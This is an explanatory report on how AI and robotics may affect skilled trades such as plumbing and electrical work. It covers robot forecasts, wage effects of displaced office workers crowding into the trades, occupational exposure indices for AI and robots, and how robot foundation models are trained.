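Forecasters have often expected useful robots too soon. Moravec's forecast put reptile-like robots at about 2001. In 2007 Bill Gates wrote in *Scientific American* that South Korea's information ministry hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013. Tesla promised 10,000 humanoids for 2025 and did not deliver them. The household robot that sold in large numbers was the robot vacuum cleaner, which does not have to grasp objects.

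Sceptics have been wrong too. In 2025 Benjie Holson, who had spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots, published a list of handling tasks he judged beyond current robots. Within months the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using simple grippers. Holson then wrote a harder list, which robots have yet to complete.

This record is good reason to distrust delivery dates, especially from companies that sell robots, but less reason to dismiss the 2026 results, because they measure what robots have already done.

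### What each side would expect by 2028

The fastest trend comes from Leet and colleagues, who found in October 2026 that the best scores on their six tasks had been doubling every 54 days. At that rate a model would reach full marks in about two months, so the trend shows that the test will soon be too easy but is little help in predicting what robots will do in 2028.

Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same ability would be a hundred times cheaper by late 2028. If reasoning time fell as fast as price, which is far from certain, their robot's average time for a successful task would drop from 280 seconds to about 71, nearly all of it movement. On this view, by 2028 general models would run ordinary robot arms in warehouses and workshops without special training for each task, and Figure and 1X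 would be close to their production targets.

If Brooks is right, robots in 2028 will sort and pack well but still fail at tasks that depend on touch. Household robots would still need remote operators for unfamiliar chores, and manufacturers would again have missed their targets.

Under both forecasts, nearly all plumbers and electricians still have work in 2028. The forecasts differ more about packers, and about the 2030s, when someone who starts an apprenticeship now would be newly qualified. A robot that could replace a leaking joint in an unfamiliar kitchen without a remote operator would be strong evidence for the faster forecast.

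## The view that the trades cannot absorb displaced office workers

The third view of manual work is that plumbers and electricians could all keep their jobs into the 2030s and still earn less, even if robots took none of their work. Its supporters expect pay to fall for two reasons. Office workers who lose their jobs would compete for the remaining physical jobs, which is known as crowding. They would also have less to spend on new kitchens and restaurant meals, so kitchen fitters and cooks would lose business.

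### Crowding and lost custom

David Autor, one of the three economists who sorted tasks into routine and non-routine, does not expect jobs to run out. He worries that automation could end up "making the valuable skills that people have highly abundant", Futurism reported. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, he said displaced workers can find other work but are "unlikely to find work that's as well paid".

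Similarly, after offices bought personal computers, many typists and telephone operators moved into service jobs and put downward pressure on wages that were already low, according to Quartz.

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) imagines the same thing on a much larger scale. Its co-author Alap Shah, who runs a company and is not an economist, talked about 5% of workers losing their jobs within a couple of years. If they found no other office work, he said, they would have to take gig and blue-collar jobs, which "puts pressure on the entire labor market" (quoted in Landymore, *If AI Causes an Office Job Wipeout, It'll Cause Huge Problems*).

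Citrini Research calls its story a scenario, not a prediction. In it, a product manager earning $180,000 a year loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. She adds one more driver to a crowded market, and her household's income falls by $135,000 a year, so a new kitchen would probably be one of the first expenses the household would cut.

Lost business would hurt some physical jobs much more than others. A family can put off repainting the house for years, but it can't put off fixing a burst pipe. Painters, kitchen fitters and restaurant staff are therefore more at risk than emergency plumbers.

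Some of the money that employers save on salaries goes to shareholders, some reaches customers as lower prices, and some pays for data centres, which need electricians. Total spending on physical work might therefore fall very little, even if a lot of it moved from fitting kitchens to building data centres. Citrini Research assumes a much worse outcome, in which the savings mostly pay for more AI, which leads to more layoffs.

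The two mechanisms also partly offset each other. An accountant who retrains as an electrician at similar pay adds to crowding but can still afford a new kitchen, while one who never finds another job cuts spending sharply but does not compete with electricians for work.

### A worked example

The United States has about 12.5 million employees in construction, mining, installation, maintenance and repair, and 17.8 million in office and administrative support. If 5% of the office group moved into the trades, the trades workforce would grow by 890,000 people, or 7.1%. If the office group also included another 10 million people in business and financial occupations, the same 5% would be about 1.4 million people, or 11% of the trades workforce. The calculation below uses the smaller inflow.

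How far pay falls depends on the elasticity of labour demand, meaning the percentage by which employers' demand for workers grows when pay falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 2 (economists write it as −2, because demand rises as pay falls), pay would have to fall by about 3.5% before employers wanted 7% more workers. As an approximation:

fall in pay = (percentage inflow of workers + percentage loss of custom) ÷ elasticity

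Two of the elasticities in the table come from research on immigration. Bratsberg and Raaum (2012), in *Immigration and Wages*, found that pay in Norwegian building trades fell by about 0.66% when newcomers increased the workforce by 1%, an elasticity of about 1.5. They compare this with the economist George Borjas's US estimate of 0.40%, an elasticity of 2.5. The third, 0.5, illustrates what would happen if customers bought little extra repair work however cheap it became.

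To estimate lost business, the example assumes that office workers buy half of all trades work and that the 5% who are displaced stop buying it altogether, which reduces demand by 2.5%. The second assumption is pessimistic, since these people have found new jobs.

| Elasticity of labour demand | Change in trades pay from crowding | Change with lost custom added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (US estimate) | −2.8% | −3.8% |
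| 1.5 (Norwegian estimate) | −4.7% | −6.4% |
| 0.5 (illustration) | −14.2% | −19.2% |

In the middle row, an electrician earning the median wage of $30.38 an hour would lose about $1.40 an hour from crowding and about $1.90 from both effects together. That loss would be unwelcome, but the electrician would still earn a good living.

The elasticity matters most, since it changes the answer fivefold. The next most important assumption is that the newcomers spread evenly across all 12.5 million jobs. Many people who say "learn a trade" have only a few trades in mind. If all 890,000 became electricians, plumbers or heating technicians, that workforce of 1.6 million would grow by more than half, which is too large a change for the formula to be reliable. Supporters of the third view are clearly right that the best-known trades are too small to take in even one in twenty office workers quickly.

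Lost custom has little effect on pay here because only the displaced workers cut their spending. In a general slump that reduced demand for trades work by 10%, pay would fall by 6.7% at the middle elasticity, even if no office workers moved into the trades. Pay would come under less pressure if the inflow were spread over ten years, since it would be about 0.7% a year and employers could make room by taking on fewer school-leavers.

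The example also holds everything else constant, so it assumes that AI removes office jobs without making anything cheaper. Economists who expect manual pay to rise reject that assumption.

### Why manual pay could rise instead

The economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a growing share of the economy. If office workers become ten times as productive while a plumber still takes a day to replace a boiler, boiler replacements become more expensive relative to other goods and services. Customers still buy them because they need hot water, and the plumber's pay rises. This effect is known as Baumol's "cost disease". Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to AI and suggest that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

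A house extension shows how cheaper office work could raise demand for builders. Suppose the drawings, permits and loan paperwork cost $10,000 and the building work costs $40,000. If AI cuts the cost of the office work to $1,000, the price of the extension falls by 18%. More families can then afford one, and each extension needs as many hours from bricklayers and electricians as before. Replacing a tap involves almost no office work, so AI would do little to raise demand for that job in this way.

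Krishan Guha of the investment firm Evercore ISI used this argument against Citrini Research's scenario. He accepted that some blue-collar workers would lose business or face new competition, but expected those with distinct skills to "see large relative wage gains", Landymore reports. A plumber's pay can rise relative to an accountant's simply because the accountant's has fallen.

A small model makes it possible to weigh crowding against the bottleneck. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, describes an economy in which output depends equally on cognitive and physical work:

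output = √(cognitive work × physical work)

This formula implies that if employers pay workers what an extra hour of their work adds to output, pay for physical work rises with the square root of the ratio of cognitive to physical work. If 7.1% more people take up physical work and nothing else changes, their pay falls by about 3.4%. If AI also raises the amount of cognitive work by 7.1%, pay returns to its original level. Even if every office worker moved into physical work, doubling its workforce, pay would hold steady as long as AI did twice as much cognitive work as people had done before.

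Whether the trades can absorb displaced office workers depends largely on how employers use AI. If a firm uses it to produce the same number of drawings with fewer architects, builders face competition from the displaced architects without getting any more orders. If the firm instead produces many more drawings at a lower price, builders get more work. The first outcome is more likely for services such as payroll processing, where customers already have as much as they want.

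The formula somewhat favours the optimistic side because it assumes that any increase in office work makes physical work more valuable. Bara also offers a timeline in which computers take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The timeline has little value as a forecast because it pairs an estimate of the world's AI computing capacity with a labour force of only 500,000 people.

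### Where the rise in pay would stop

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks how long such pay could last if AI eventually learned to do all work, including physical work by controlling machines. He calls a type of work a bottleneck if, without more of it, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. His possible examples include sheltering people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, which together cover much of what the skilled trades do. Workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn "large temporary wage premiums".

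The premium ends when a machine can do the work. If replacing an hour of a person's work takes α units of computing, including energy and machinery, and each unit could produce output worth A elsewhere, the person's hourly pay cannot stay above A × α. If a robot could do an hour of plumbing for $50, competition would keep a plumber's pay at or below about $50 an hour, however rich everyone else became. Until such a robot exists, a plumber's pay depends on how scarce plumbers are and how badly customers need them.

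Restrepo also describes two ways the premium could end. Pay adjusts gradually if automation is held back by a shortage of computing capacity, but it can drop suddenly if nobody knows how to automate the work and then somebody finds out. Plumbing looks more like the second case, because robots still lack the necessary dexterity. Anyone who spends five years training because of today's wages therefore risks a sudden drop in pay. However, companies would still have to build and sell robots in large numbers, which should make the drop less sudden than in the model.

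Restrepo's model also allows for crowding. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow without more of it, and lists hospitality as a possible example. People may keep this work permanently, but only because so many can do it that their pay is too low for a machine to be worth using.

Bottleneck work can have the same problem. Restrepo's list of possible bottlenecks includes delivery, which most people with a driving licence can learn quickly. His premium reflects the scarcity of a skill, so it matters how fast others can learn it. If displaced office workers can become delivery drivers within a month, drivers will not stay scarce for long, even if the economy cannot do without them.

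### Expertise and entry barriers

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains how automation can raise pay in one job and lower it in another by changing how many people can do the work. It compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost their filing and simple arithmetic and kept the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so wages rose by 39% over about four decades while employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the complicated tracking and pricing and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do the remaining work, and wages fell by 13% while employment rose by 175%.

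They found the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in descriptions of each job's tasks. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%. The measure may miss some of the skill in manual work, because plain words like "tighten the joint" can describe a task that takes years to do well.

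Expertise protects electricians from crowding much better than it protects cleaners. A laid-off administrator could start cleaning offices within weeks, but in most states would need years of training and a licence to legally wire a house alone. In Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), Autor adds that people rarely change occupations drastically in mid-career, and that such shifts usually happen between generations. In *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis* (2026), Schwab Wangers also doubts that displaced professionals can simply switch to a trade.

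If they are right, the trades will offer little help to today's displaced office workers, and those workers will do little to lower trades pay. They would instead crowd into jobs that are easy to enter. Autor told Mounk that much recent job growth for Americans without a degree has been in hourly service work, which pays relatively poorly and offers little security. Pressure on the skilled trades would come later, as school-leavers who might once have become accountants applied for apprenticeships.

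AI could also lower the barrier itself. In the interview that Conversable Economist excerpted, Autor gave replacing a rusty water heater, coding an app and diagnosing a patient as examples of expertise. With a phone camera and an AI model, a novice replacing a water heater could identify the valves, work out which parts to buy and follow the steps in the right order, but would still have to cut and join the pipe and notice when a thread was going in crooked. Autor and Thompson include the skilled trades among the fields where AI tools could let more people do valuable work, given appropriate training.

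Whether this would raise or lower a plumber's pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it handles quotes, orders and appointments, plumbers can spend more of the day on work that few people can do, as accounting clerks did. If it diagnoses faults and guides a beginner through the repair, plumbing could have more jobs at lower pay, as happened with inventory clerks.

Evidence for the second possibility comes mostly from outside the trades. Autor and Thompson cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI tools helped new customer-service agents reach mastery sooner. Language models are much better suited to answering customers than to soldering. Licensing would also slow the change, since using a good app does not make a householder a licensed electrician. A more likely first step is for one licensed plumber to send out several less-trained helpers with AI guidance and check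 their work. The plumber who owns the firm might then earn more, while employed plumbers might face new competition from the helpers.

### Evidence from Norwegian building sites

In Norway, many new workers were able to enter some construction trades but not others. Foreign electricians generally had to pass tests before they could practise, and the rules for plumbers also kept most newcomers out, but anyone could work as a carpenter or painter. Bratsberg and Raaum used payroll records to follow about 217,000 native-born construction workers from 1998 to 2005. In that period, the immigrant share of the workforce doubled in carpentry firms and rose by half in painting firms, but hardly changed in plumbing and electrical firms.

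A 10% rise in the number of immigrants in a trade left native workers' pay about 0.6% lower than it would otherwise have been. The effect was easy to miss because the workers who left the crowded trades tended to be the worst paid, which raised the average. Painters' average pay appeared to grow by 3.7% a year, but by only 2.7% once Bratsberg and Raaum excluded people who had left. The researchers think this kind of distortion may help explain why reviews of the research usually find that immigration has little or no effect on pay.

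*Labour Immigration and Union Strength* (Finseraas, Røed and Schøne, 2018) studied a much larger inflow. After the European Union admitted ten countries in 2004, many workers from Poland and the Baltic states moved to Norway, and by 2013 immigrants made up nearly half the workforce in several unlicensed building trades. The study compared native workers whose qualifications led to licensed trades with those whose qualifications did not, before and after 2004.

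Among people who stayed in the same job, hourly pay in the unlicensed group fell about 2% behind pay in the licensed group, and the gap grew to 4.6% by 2009–2013. Among everyone who was working in construction in 2003, whether or not they stayed, the unlicensed group was employed for about four months less than the licensed group between then and 2013.

These losses are modest for such a large inflow, and suggest that the bottom row of the worked example is too pessimistic. But Norway's national wage bargaining may have softened the effect on people who kept their jobs. Both studies measure how far pay in open trades fell behind pay in protected ones, so they cannot show whether pay in the trades as a whole rose or fell. Customers also benefited, as Bratsberg and Raaum found that prices rose more slowly for the kinds of building work that attracted more immigrants.

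The comparison with displaced American office workers is imperfect, because some differences suggest a smaller effect on the trades and others a larger one. A carpenter from Poland could compete for work immediately, while a former accountant would first need to learn the trade. But immigrants usually add demand, because they need housing and goods. About half of the immigrants in the Norwegian construction data were not registered as residents, so they probably added less than usual. Displaced office workers would add none, since they are already customers and would have less to spend.

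Licences might also protect American electricians less than they protected Norwegian ones. In Norway, licences kept foreign workers out largely because qualifications from abroad did not count, but an American office worker can apply for an apprenticeship like anyone else. The licence would delay that person from competing with qualified electricians by four or five years, whereas they could compete with office cleaners within weeks.

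## How exposure to AI and to robots is measured, occupation by occupation

The claim that AI threatens office work more than physical work comes largely from exposure scores, which researchers calculate for hundreds of occupations. Nearly all recent scores support this claim. But Yu points out that two well-known AI indices both draw on O*NET, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent sources. The scores also measure different things, such as the abilities a job requires or the requests people type into a chatbot.

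### Early scores put manual work at risk

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne produced the best-known early scores in 2013. They labelled 70 occupations by hand, then trained a statistical model on nine O*NET ratings to estimate how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. The model put about 47% of US jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%, according to *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026). Low-paid jobs requiring little education generally had the highest probabilities. Frey and Osborne expected creativity and social skill to protect many office workers. They also counted the difficulty of handling objects in cluttered places as an obstacle to automation, but still gave roofers a probability of 90%.

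In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) broke O*NET's work activities into 15,817 small steps and grouped the steps by content. Planning and design scored highest on recent AI measures, and physical work with tools scored lowest. On Frey and Osborne's earlier measure, physical work with tools scored highest and planning and design lowest. Because such rankings can reverse in about ten years, even one that is right today is a poor guide to a forty-year career.

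### Scoring abilities and tasks

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans measured each occupation's exposure to AI through the human abilities it requires. They asked people how closely each of a list of AI applications relates to abilities in O*NET, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities closely related to those applications. They published scores for 774 occupations in 2021 and later made a version for language models.

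Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks instead, in their 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, describe how the method works. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, either alone or with additional software. The main score counts tasks that need additional software at half weight:

exposure = share of tasks a model could speed up alone + ½ × share it could speed up only with additional software

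If a model alone could halve the time for 30% of an occupation's tasks, and a model with additional software could do so for another 40%, the occupation would score 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, because tasks that need the additional software count half. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the raters had in mind a model that could read only text, and only about 2,000 words at a time. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also found that a simple rule matched GPT-4's judgments 81% of the time. Under this rule, tasks that require someone to sense, move through or touch the physical world have no exposure, and all other tasks have some. The task scores therefore largely restate the difference between desk work and physical work.

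### What people use AI for

Microsoft researchers led by Kiran Tomlinson studied how people used AI by matching 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, from nine months of 2024, to the work activities in O*NET. An occupation's score depends on how many of its activities people used Copilot for, how often Copilot completed them, and how much of each activity it could help with. The table shows some of these scores beside Frey and Osborne's, using figures from Broady and colleagues.

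| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Copilot: activities covered | Copilot: completion | Copilot: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Dishwasher | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Telemarketer | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Customer service representative | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Editor | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Writer | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

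Roofers score close to zero because Copilot's users hardly ever asked for help with the kinds of work roofers do. On the few of roofers' activities that did come up, Copilot had a higher completion rate than on writers' activities. AI can apparently handle the small amount of desk work in a roofer's job well enough.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), researchers at Anthropic, measure "observed exposure" in *Labor market impacts of AI*. The measure combines what a language model could do in theory with data on how people use Claude, giving more weight to work-related uses and to those where Claude does the task itself. In computer and mathematical jobs, a language model could in theory help with 94% of tasks, but people were using Claude for only 33%. Workers in the most exposed occupations are more likely to be older, female, highly educated and well paid, according to a summary by the law firm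 Lewis Silkin, *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026).

Observed use reflects what employers are doing more closely than theoretical capability does, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga note that it also fits the US government's employment projections better. But it covers only one company's customers, and the data are from August and November 2025. A low figure may mean that AI is bad at a task, that an employer has banned its use, or that nobody has tried using it.

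### Workers' ratings of AI output

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience in an occupation to judge AI's work directly. The team chose 6,648 O*NET tasks that involve text and that GPT-4 had judged could be done at least 10% faster with a language model. The team wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 AI models. Raters scored each result from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it, with 7 meaning just good enough to use without edits. The July 2026 version draws on more than 60,000 ratings, up from about 17,000 in an earlier version.

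Across all the models, 60% of results scored 7 or higher, and the best models of late 2025 reached about 70%. If progress continued at the same pace, the best models would succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, though Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario. The success rate was only about seven percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long.

Across job types, AI did worst on legal tasks, with 49.8% good enough to use, and best on installation, maintenance and repair tasks, with 69.0%. Construction was close behind at 68.4%.

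These figures cover only the written part of each job. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) multiplied the success rate by the share of tasks that passed GPT-4's initial screening. They estimated that AI could complete 12% of all tasks in construction and 52% in computer and mathematical jobs. Almost all the gap comes from the screening, since success rates vary little between types of job. Like the roofers in the Copilot data, builders are less exposed to AI because most of their work isn't text.

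The workers' ratings are the best evidence of exposure to AI, because the raters knew the work. But they leave out a lot of office work. Every prompt contained all the information the model needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and no task required the model to open a file or talk to a colleague.

Collecting human ratings is expensive, so many exposure studies use AI models as raters instead. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested 33 AI raters on responses that workers had scored. All of them could tell better responses from worse ones more often than chance. But the share of responses they rated good enough ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Rankings from AI raters are therefore more reliable than their percentages. The workers' ratings were also too noisy to compare individual occupations reliably, so averages for groups of jobs are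 safer.

### An index of exposure to robots

Seamans, who had helped create the ability-based AI index, worked with Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson to build a matching one for robots. They used an AI model to extract a list of robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents, and condensed the list to 16.

| Area | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Grasping; fine movements within the hand; using tools; handling soft or unpredictable objects |
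| Movement | Travelling over ground; travelling through air or water |
| Navigation | Mapping and locating itself; planning a route |
| Perception | Sight and similar senses; touch and force |
| Reasoning | Working out how to do a task |
| Contact with people | Communicating; giving physical help |
| Contact with other robots | Coordinating as a group |
| Independence | Monitoring and maintaining itself; completing a mission alone |

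A second AI model rated how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, answering from the perspectives of four professions, including robotics engineer and occupational therapist. Sartor and colleagues averaged the ratings and divided by four to give each pair a score between 0 and 1.

An ability's total relatedness to robots, R, is the sum of its 16 scores. Manual dexterity has an R of 7.00, partly because all four manipulation capabilities received the maximum score. Written expression has an R of 0.31.

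The next step is to weight each ability by how much an occupation depends on it. O*NET rates an ability's importance to the occupation from 1 to 5 and the level required from 0 to 7:

weight = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

raw exposure = sum of (R × weight) over all abilities ÷ sum of the weights

Suppose jobs required only manual dexterity and written expression. The table uses the real values of R, but the importance and level ratings for a bricklayer and a paralegal are made up.

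| | Manual dexterity: importance, level | Weight | Written expression: importance, level | Weight | Raw exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricklayer | 4, 4 | 0.457 | 2, 2 | 0.114 | 5.66 |
| Paralegal | 2, 1 | 0.057 | 4, 5 | 0.571 | 0.92 |

The bricklayer's score is (7.00 × 0.457 + 0.31 × 0.114) ÷ (0.457 + 0.114) = 5.66. Because the score is a weighted average, the bricklayer's is close to the 7.00 for dexterity and the paralegal's is close to the 0.31 for writing.

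Finally, Sartor and colleagues subtracted the average for all 774 occupations from each occupation's score and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. An average occupation therefore scores zero, and the scores range from −2.38 to 2.11.

### Construction is highest for robots and lowest for AI

Pile-driver operators have the highest robot exposure of any occupation, followed by sewing machine operators. University language teachers have the lowest. Exposure tends to be higher in jobs that pay less and much higher in jobs that require less education.

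To compare robots with AI, Sartor and colleagues used the 682 occupations that also appear in the language-model version of the older index. They averaged the scores within 22 job families, such as construction or legal work. The table shows some of these averages.

| Job family | Robot exposure | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving goods | 1.01 | −0.73 |
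| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |

The rank correlation between the two columns across all 22 families is −0.93 (−1 would mean one ranking was the exact reverse of the other). Construction has the highest exposure to robots and the lowest to AI.

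This pattern arises partly because each score is a weighted average, so the more a job depends on physical abilities, the less weight remains for reading and writing. Sartor and colleagues also tried a much cruder index, which ignored the 16 capabilities and scored 19 physical abilities as one and all others as zero. Its ranking of occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with that of the full index. The full index is therefore good at separating physical jobs from desk jobs, but that distinction is usually obvious without an index.

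The ranking does not depend much on which AI model did the rating, since a second model produced nearly the same order. Seven people who rated 50 of the pairs also broadly agreed with the AI on the order, though they usually gave higher scores.

Sartor and colleagues then applied the scores to industries. Only 18% of US workers are in industries with high robot exposure, while 43% are in industries with high AI exposure. "High" means more than half a standard deviation above the average industry, so these figures don't measure how many workers machines could replace. They partly reflect the large number of people who work in schools and hospitals, which have low robot exposure.

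### Why construction's high score does not mean robots will soon replace builders

The AI rater was told to "assume the robot possesses the stated capability" and to ignore cost, reliability, regulation and whether present-day robots could do the work as well as a person. The index therefore describes which jobs would be affected if robots gained all 16 capabilities. Sartor and colleagues call it an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work.

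The standardised scores cannot measure progress towards that point either. If robots became twice as capable at everything, the average occupation would still score zero and builders would still score about 1.1.

Adding the capabilities together also hides how much they depend on one another. When Sartor and colleagues removed touch from the index, the average occupation moved by only 0.4 percentile points, the smallest change for any capability. Yet Rodney Brooks considers touch essential to human dexterity. A plumber tightening a joint needs grip, sight, touch and judgment at once, and a robot with only three of these might leave the joint leaking. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot represent tasks that need several capabilities simultaneously.

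Other researchers start from what robots have already done. Michael Webb compared job tasks with the text of robot patents, which mostly describe programmed factory machines from past decades. Anthropic's robot index is based on whether robots demonstrated today could do each physical task. Both rankings resemble that of Sartor and colleagues, because all three separate physical work from desk work. But they can differ widely on a single occupation. Dentists rank high in the index by Sartor and colleagues, because dentistry requires precise hand movements, and score close to zero in Anthropic's, because it counts only what robots have demonstrated.

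Someone deciding whether to train as an electrician needs to know what robots can do now and what they might do later. An index of demonstrated abilities is more useful for the next few years, and the one by Sartor and colleagues for judging which jobs robots could affect later.

### Separating mental difficulty, physical deployment and regulation

In a paper in a George Washington University series, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rated tasks from 0 to 4 separately for mental difficulty, physical difficulty and regulation, because a single score cannot show why a task is hard to automate. They asked what it would take for AI to cut the time a worker spends on a task by at least half.

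They also split tasks that combine different kinds of work. O*NET may list "diagnose and repair heating systems" as one task, although it involves both judgment and manual work. They rated the diagnosis 2 for mental difficulty and 0 for physical difficulty, and the repair 1 for mental and 3 for physical. Rating the diagnosis as purely digital overstates how much of it AI can do, because someone still has to take the readings and listen to the boiler.

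Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three AI models rate the physical difficulty of 23,850 combinations of tasks and activities across 923 occupations. When the ratings differed, the models were given one another's reasoning. The researchers then estimated the share of all US working time spent at each level of difficulty.

| Physical difficulty | What the task involves | Share of US working time |
|---|---|---|
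| 0 | Nothing beyond a computer | 48.9% |
| 1 | Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | 14.8% |
| 2 | Handling objects in a workplace arranged for the task | 16.2% |
| 3 | Handling objects in variable, partly unpredictable places | 19.5% |
| 4 | Fast, continuous action in which a five-second pause would cause failure | 0.6% |

About 36% of working time therefore involves handling things, and more than half of that time is spent in places not set up for machines. This split is more useful than a single robot score because it distinguishes a packer at a fixed station from a heating technician in a customer's cellar. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect robots to reach the skilled trades in 2035 or later, but they base that date on their reading of progress in robotics, not on the ratings.

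On the office side, an estimated 40.2% of working time goes to tasks whose mental demands AI can meet, that need no physical equipment and that face no professional or legal barrier. AI could help with these tasks, which is a much weaker claim than that it could replace 40% of workers.

Only 8.0% of working time goes to tasks where the law restricts the use of AI, and another 11.5% to tasks where professional standards or liability restrict it. These ratings measure whether the rules stop a licensed worker from using AI. An electrician who asks a chatbot about a wiring diagram, for example, breaks no law. The ratings do not measure whether a machine could legally do the wiring without an electrician, so the low figures are weak evidence of how well licences protect the trades.

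### What exposure scores cannot tell a worker

A single exposure score averages over very different parts of a job. Gao and Huang give the example of a plumber called to a burst pipe, who has to take down the address, calm the customer, find the leak, cut out the damaged section and send the bill. A language model can already handle the messages and the bill, but no robot in use can crawl under the sink.

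Jobs with nearly the same score can also fare very differently. Broady and colleagues found that, among the jobs Frey and Osborne considered most at risk, employment of telemarketers fell by 51% between 2019 and 2024, while employment of models rose by 131%.

Scores describe an average job, so electricians who wire new flats share a score with those who repair old houses. The job described is sometimes outdated. In early 2026, O*NET still listed developing film in a darkroom among photographers' skills.

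A job with low exposure to AI isn't necessarily a good one. Yu compared AI exposure with O*NET's ratings of 21 working conditions, including hazards, outdoor work, repetitive movements and how little say workers have over their tasks. Jobs with less exposure to AI tended to have worse conditions, though the link weakened once Yu accounted for physical demands, training and pay. An accountant who moved into roofing to escape AI would have a lower exposure score, but the score wouldn't reflect the added heights and bad weather.

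## What robots can and cannot do by hand in 2026

Exposure scores show which jobs robots could affect if they gained a long list of abilities. Among those abilities, robots have made much more progress in travelling from place to place than in handling objects, largely because travel allows bigger mistakes. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

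### How a robot foundation model works

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed. A robot foundation model works out each movement from what the robot senses. Given an instruction such as "put the wrench in the toolbox", it repeats a short cycle:

1. The cameras take new images, and sensors in the joints report where the arms and fingers are.
2. The model combines these readings with the instruction.
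3. It produces a list of numbers that describe the next small movement.
4. The motors make the movement, and the cycle starts again.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces this approach to Google. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to divide a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but it needed other software to turn a step such as "pick up a rag" into movement. A year later, Google researchers took a model that could already interpret images and text and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The new model, RT-2, directly produced the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Its largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and could issue only one to three commands a second.

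Newer systems divide the work between layers to gain speed. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow layer interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast layer turns the result into movement 200 times a second. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast layer now controls the whole body, from the legs to the fingers, using images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips and the position of every joint. A third layer keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel.

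Developers usually train the model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns from broad data. Companies have chosen different kinds of data for this stage, including text and pictures, generated video, simulations and recordings of real robots. Figure has also used video of people at home. In its *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned to find its way through cluttered homes from human video alone.

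In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers adapt the model to a particular task. Benjie Holson, who wrote the list of difficult handling tasks, explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a person guides the robot through the task remotely hundreds of times, and the model learns to make similar movements when it sees similar images. Pretraining seems to make this stage more effective. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which a pretrained and fine-tuned model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

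Learning from demonstrations prepares a robot poorly for situations that weren't demonstrated. If the wrench falls behind the toolbox, and no demonstration included a fallen wrench, the fine-tuning gives the robot little guidance. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes the biggest challenge in robotics as doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, rather than dexterity. Roboticists call this ability "transfer", and a robot plumber would need it far more than a robot packer would.

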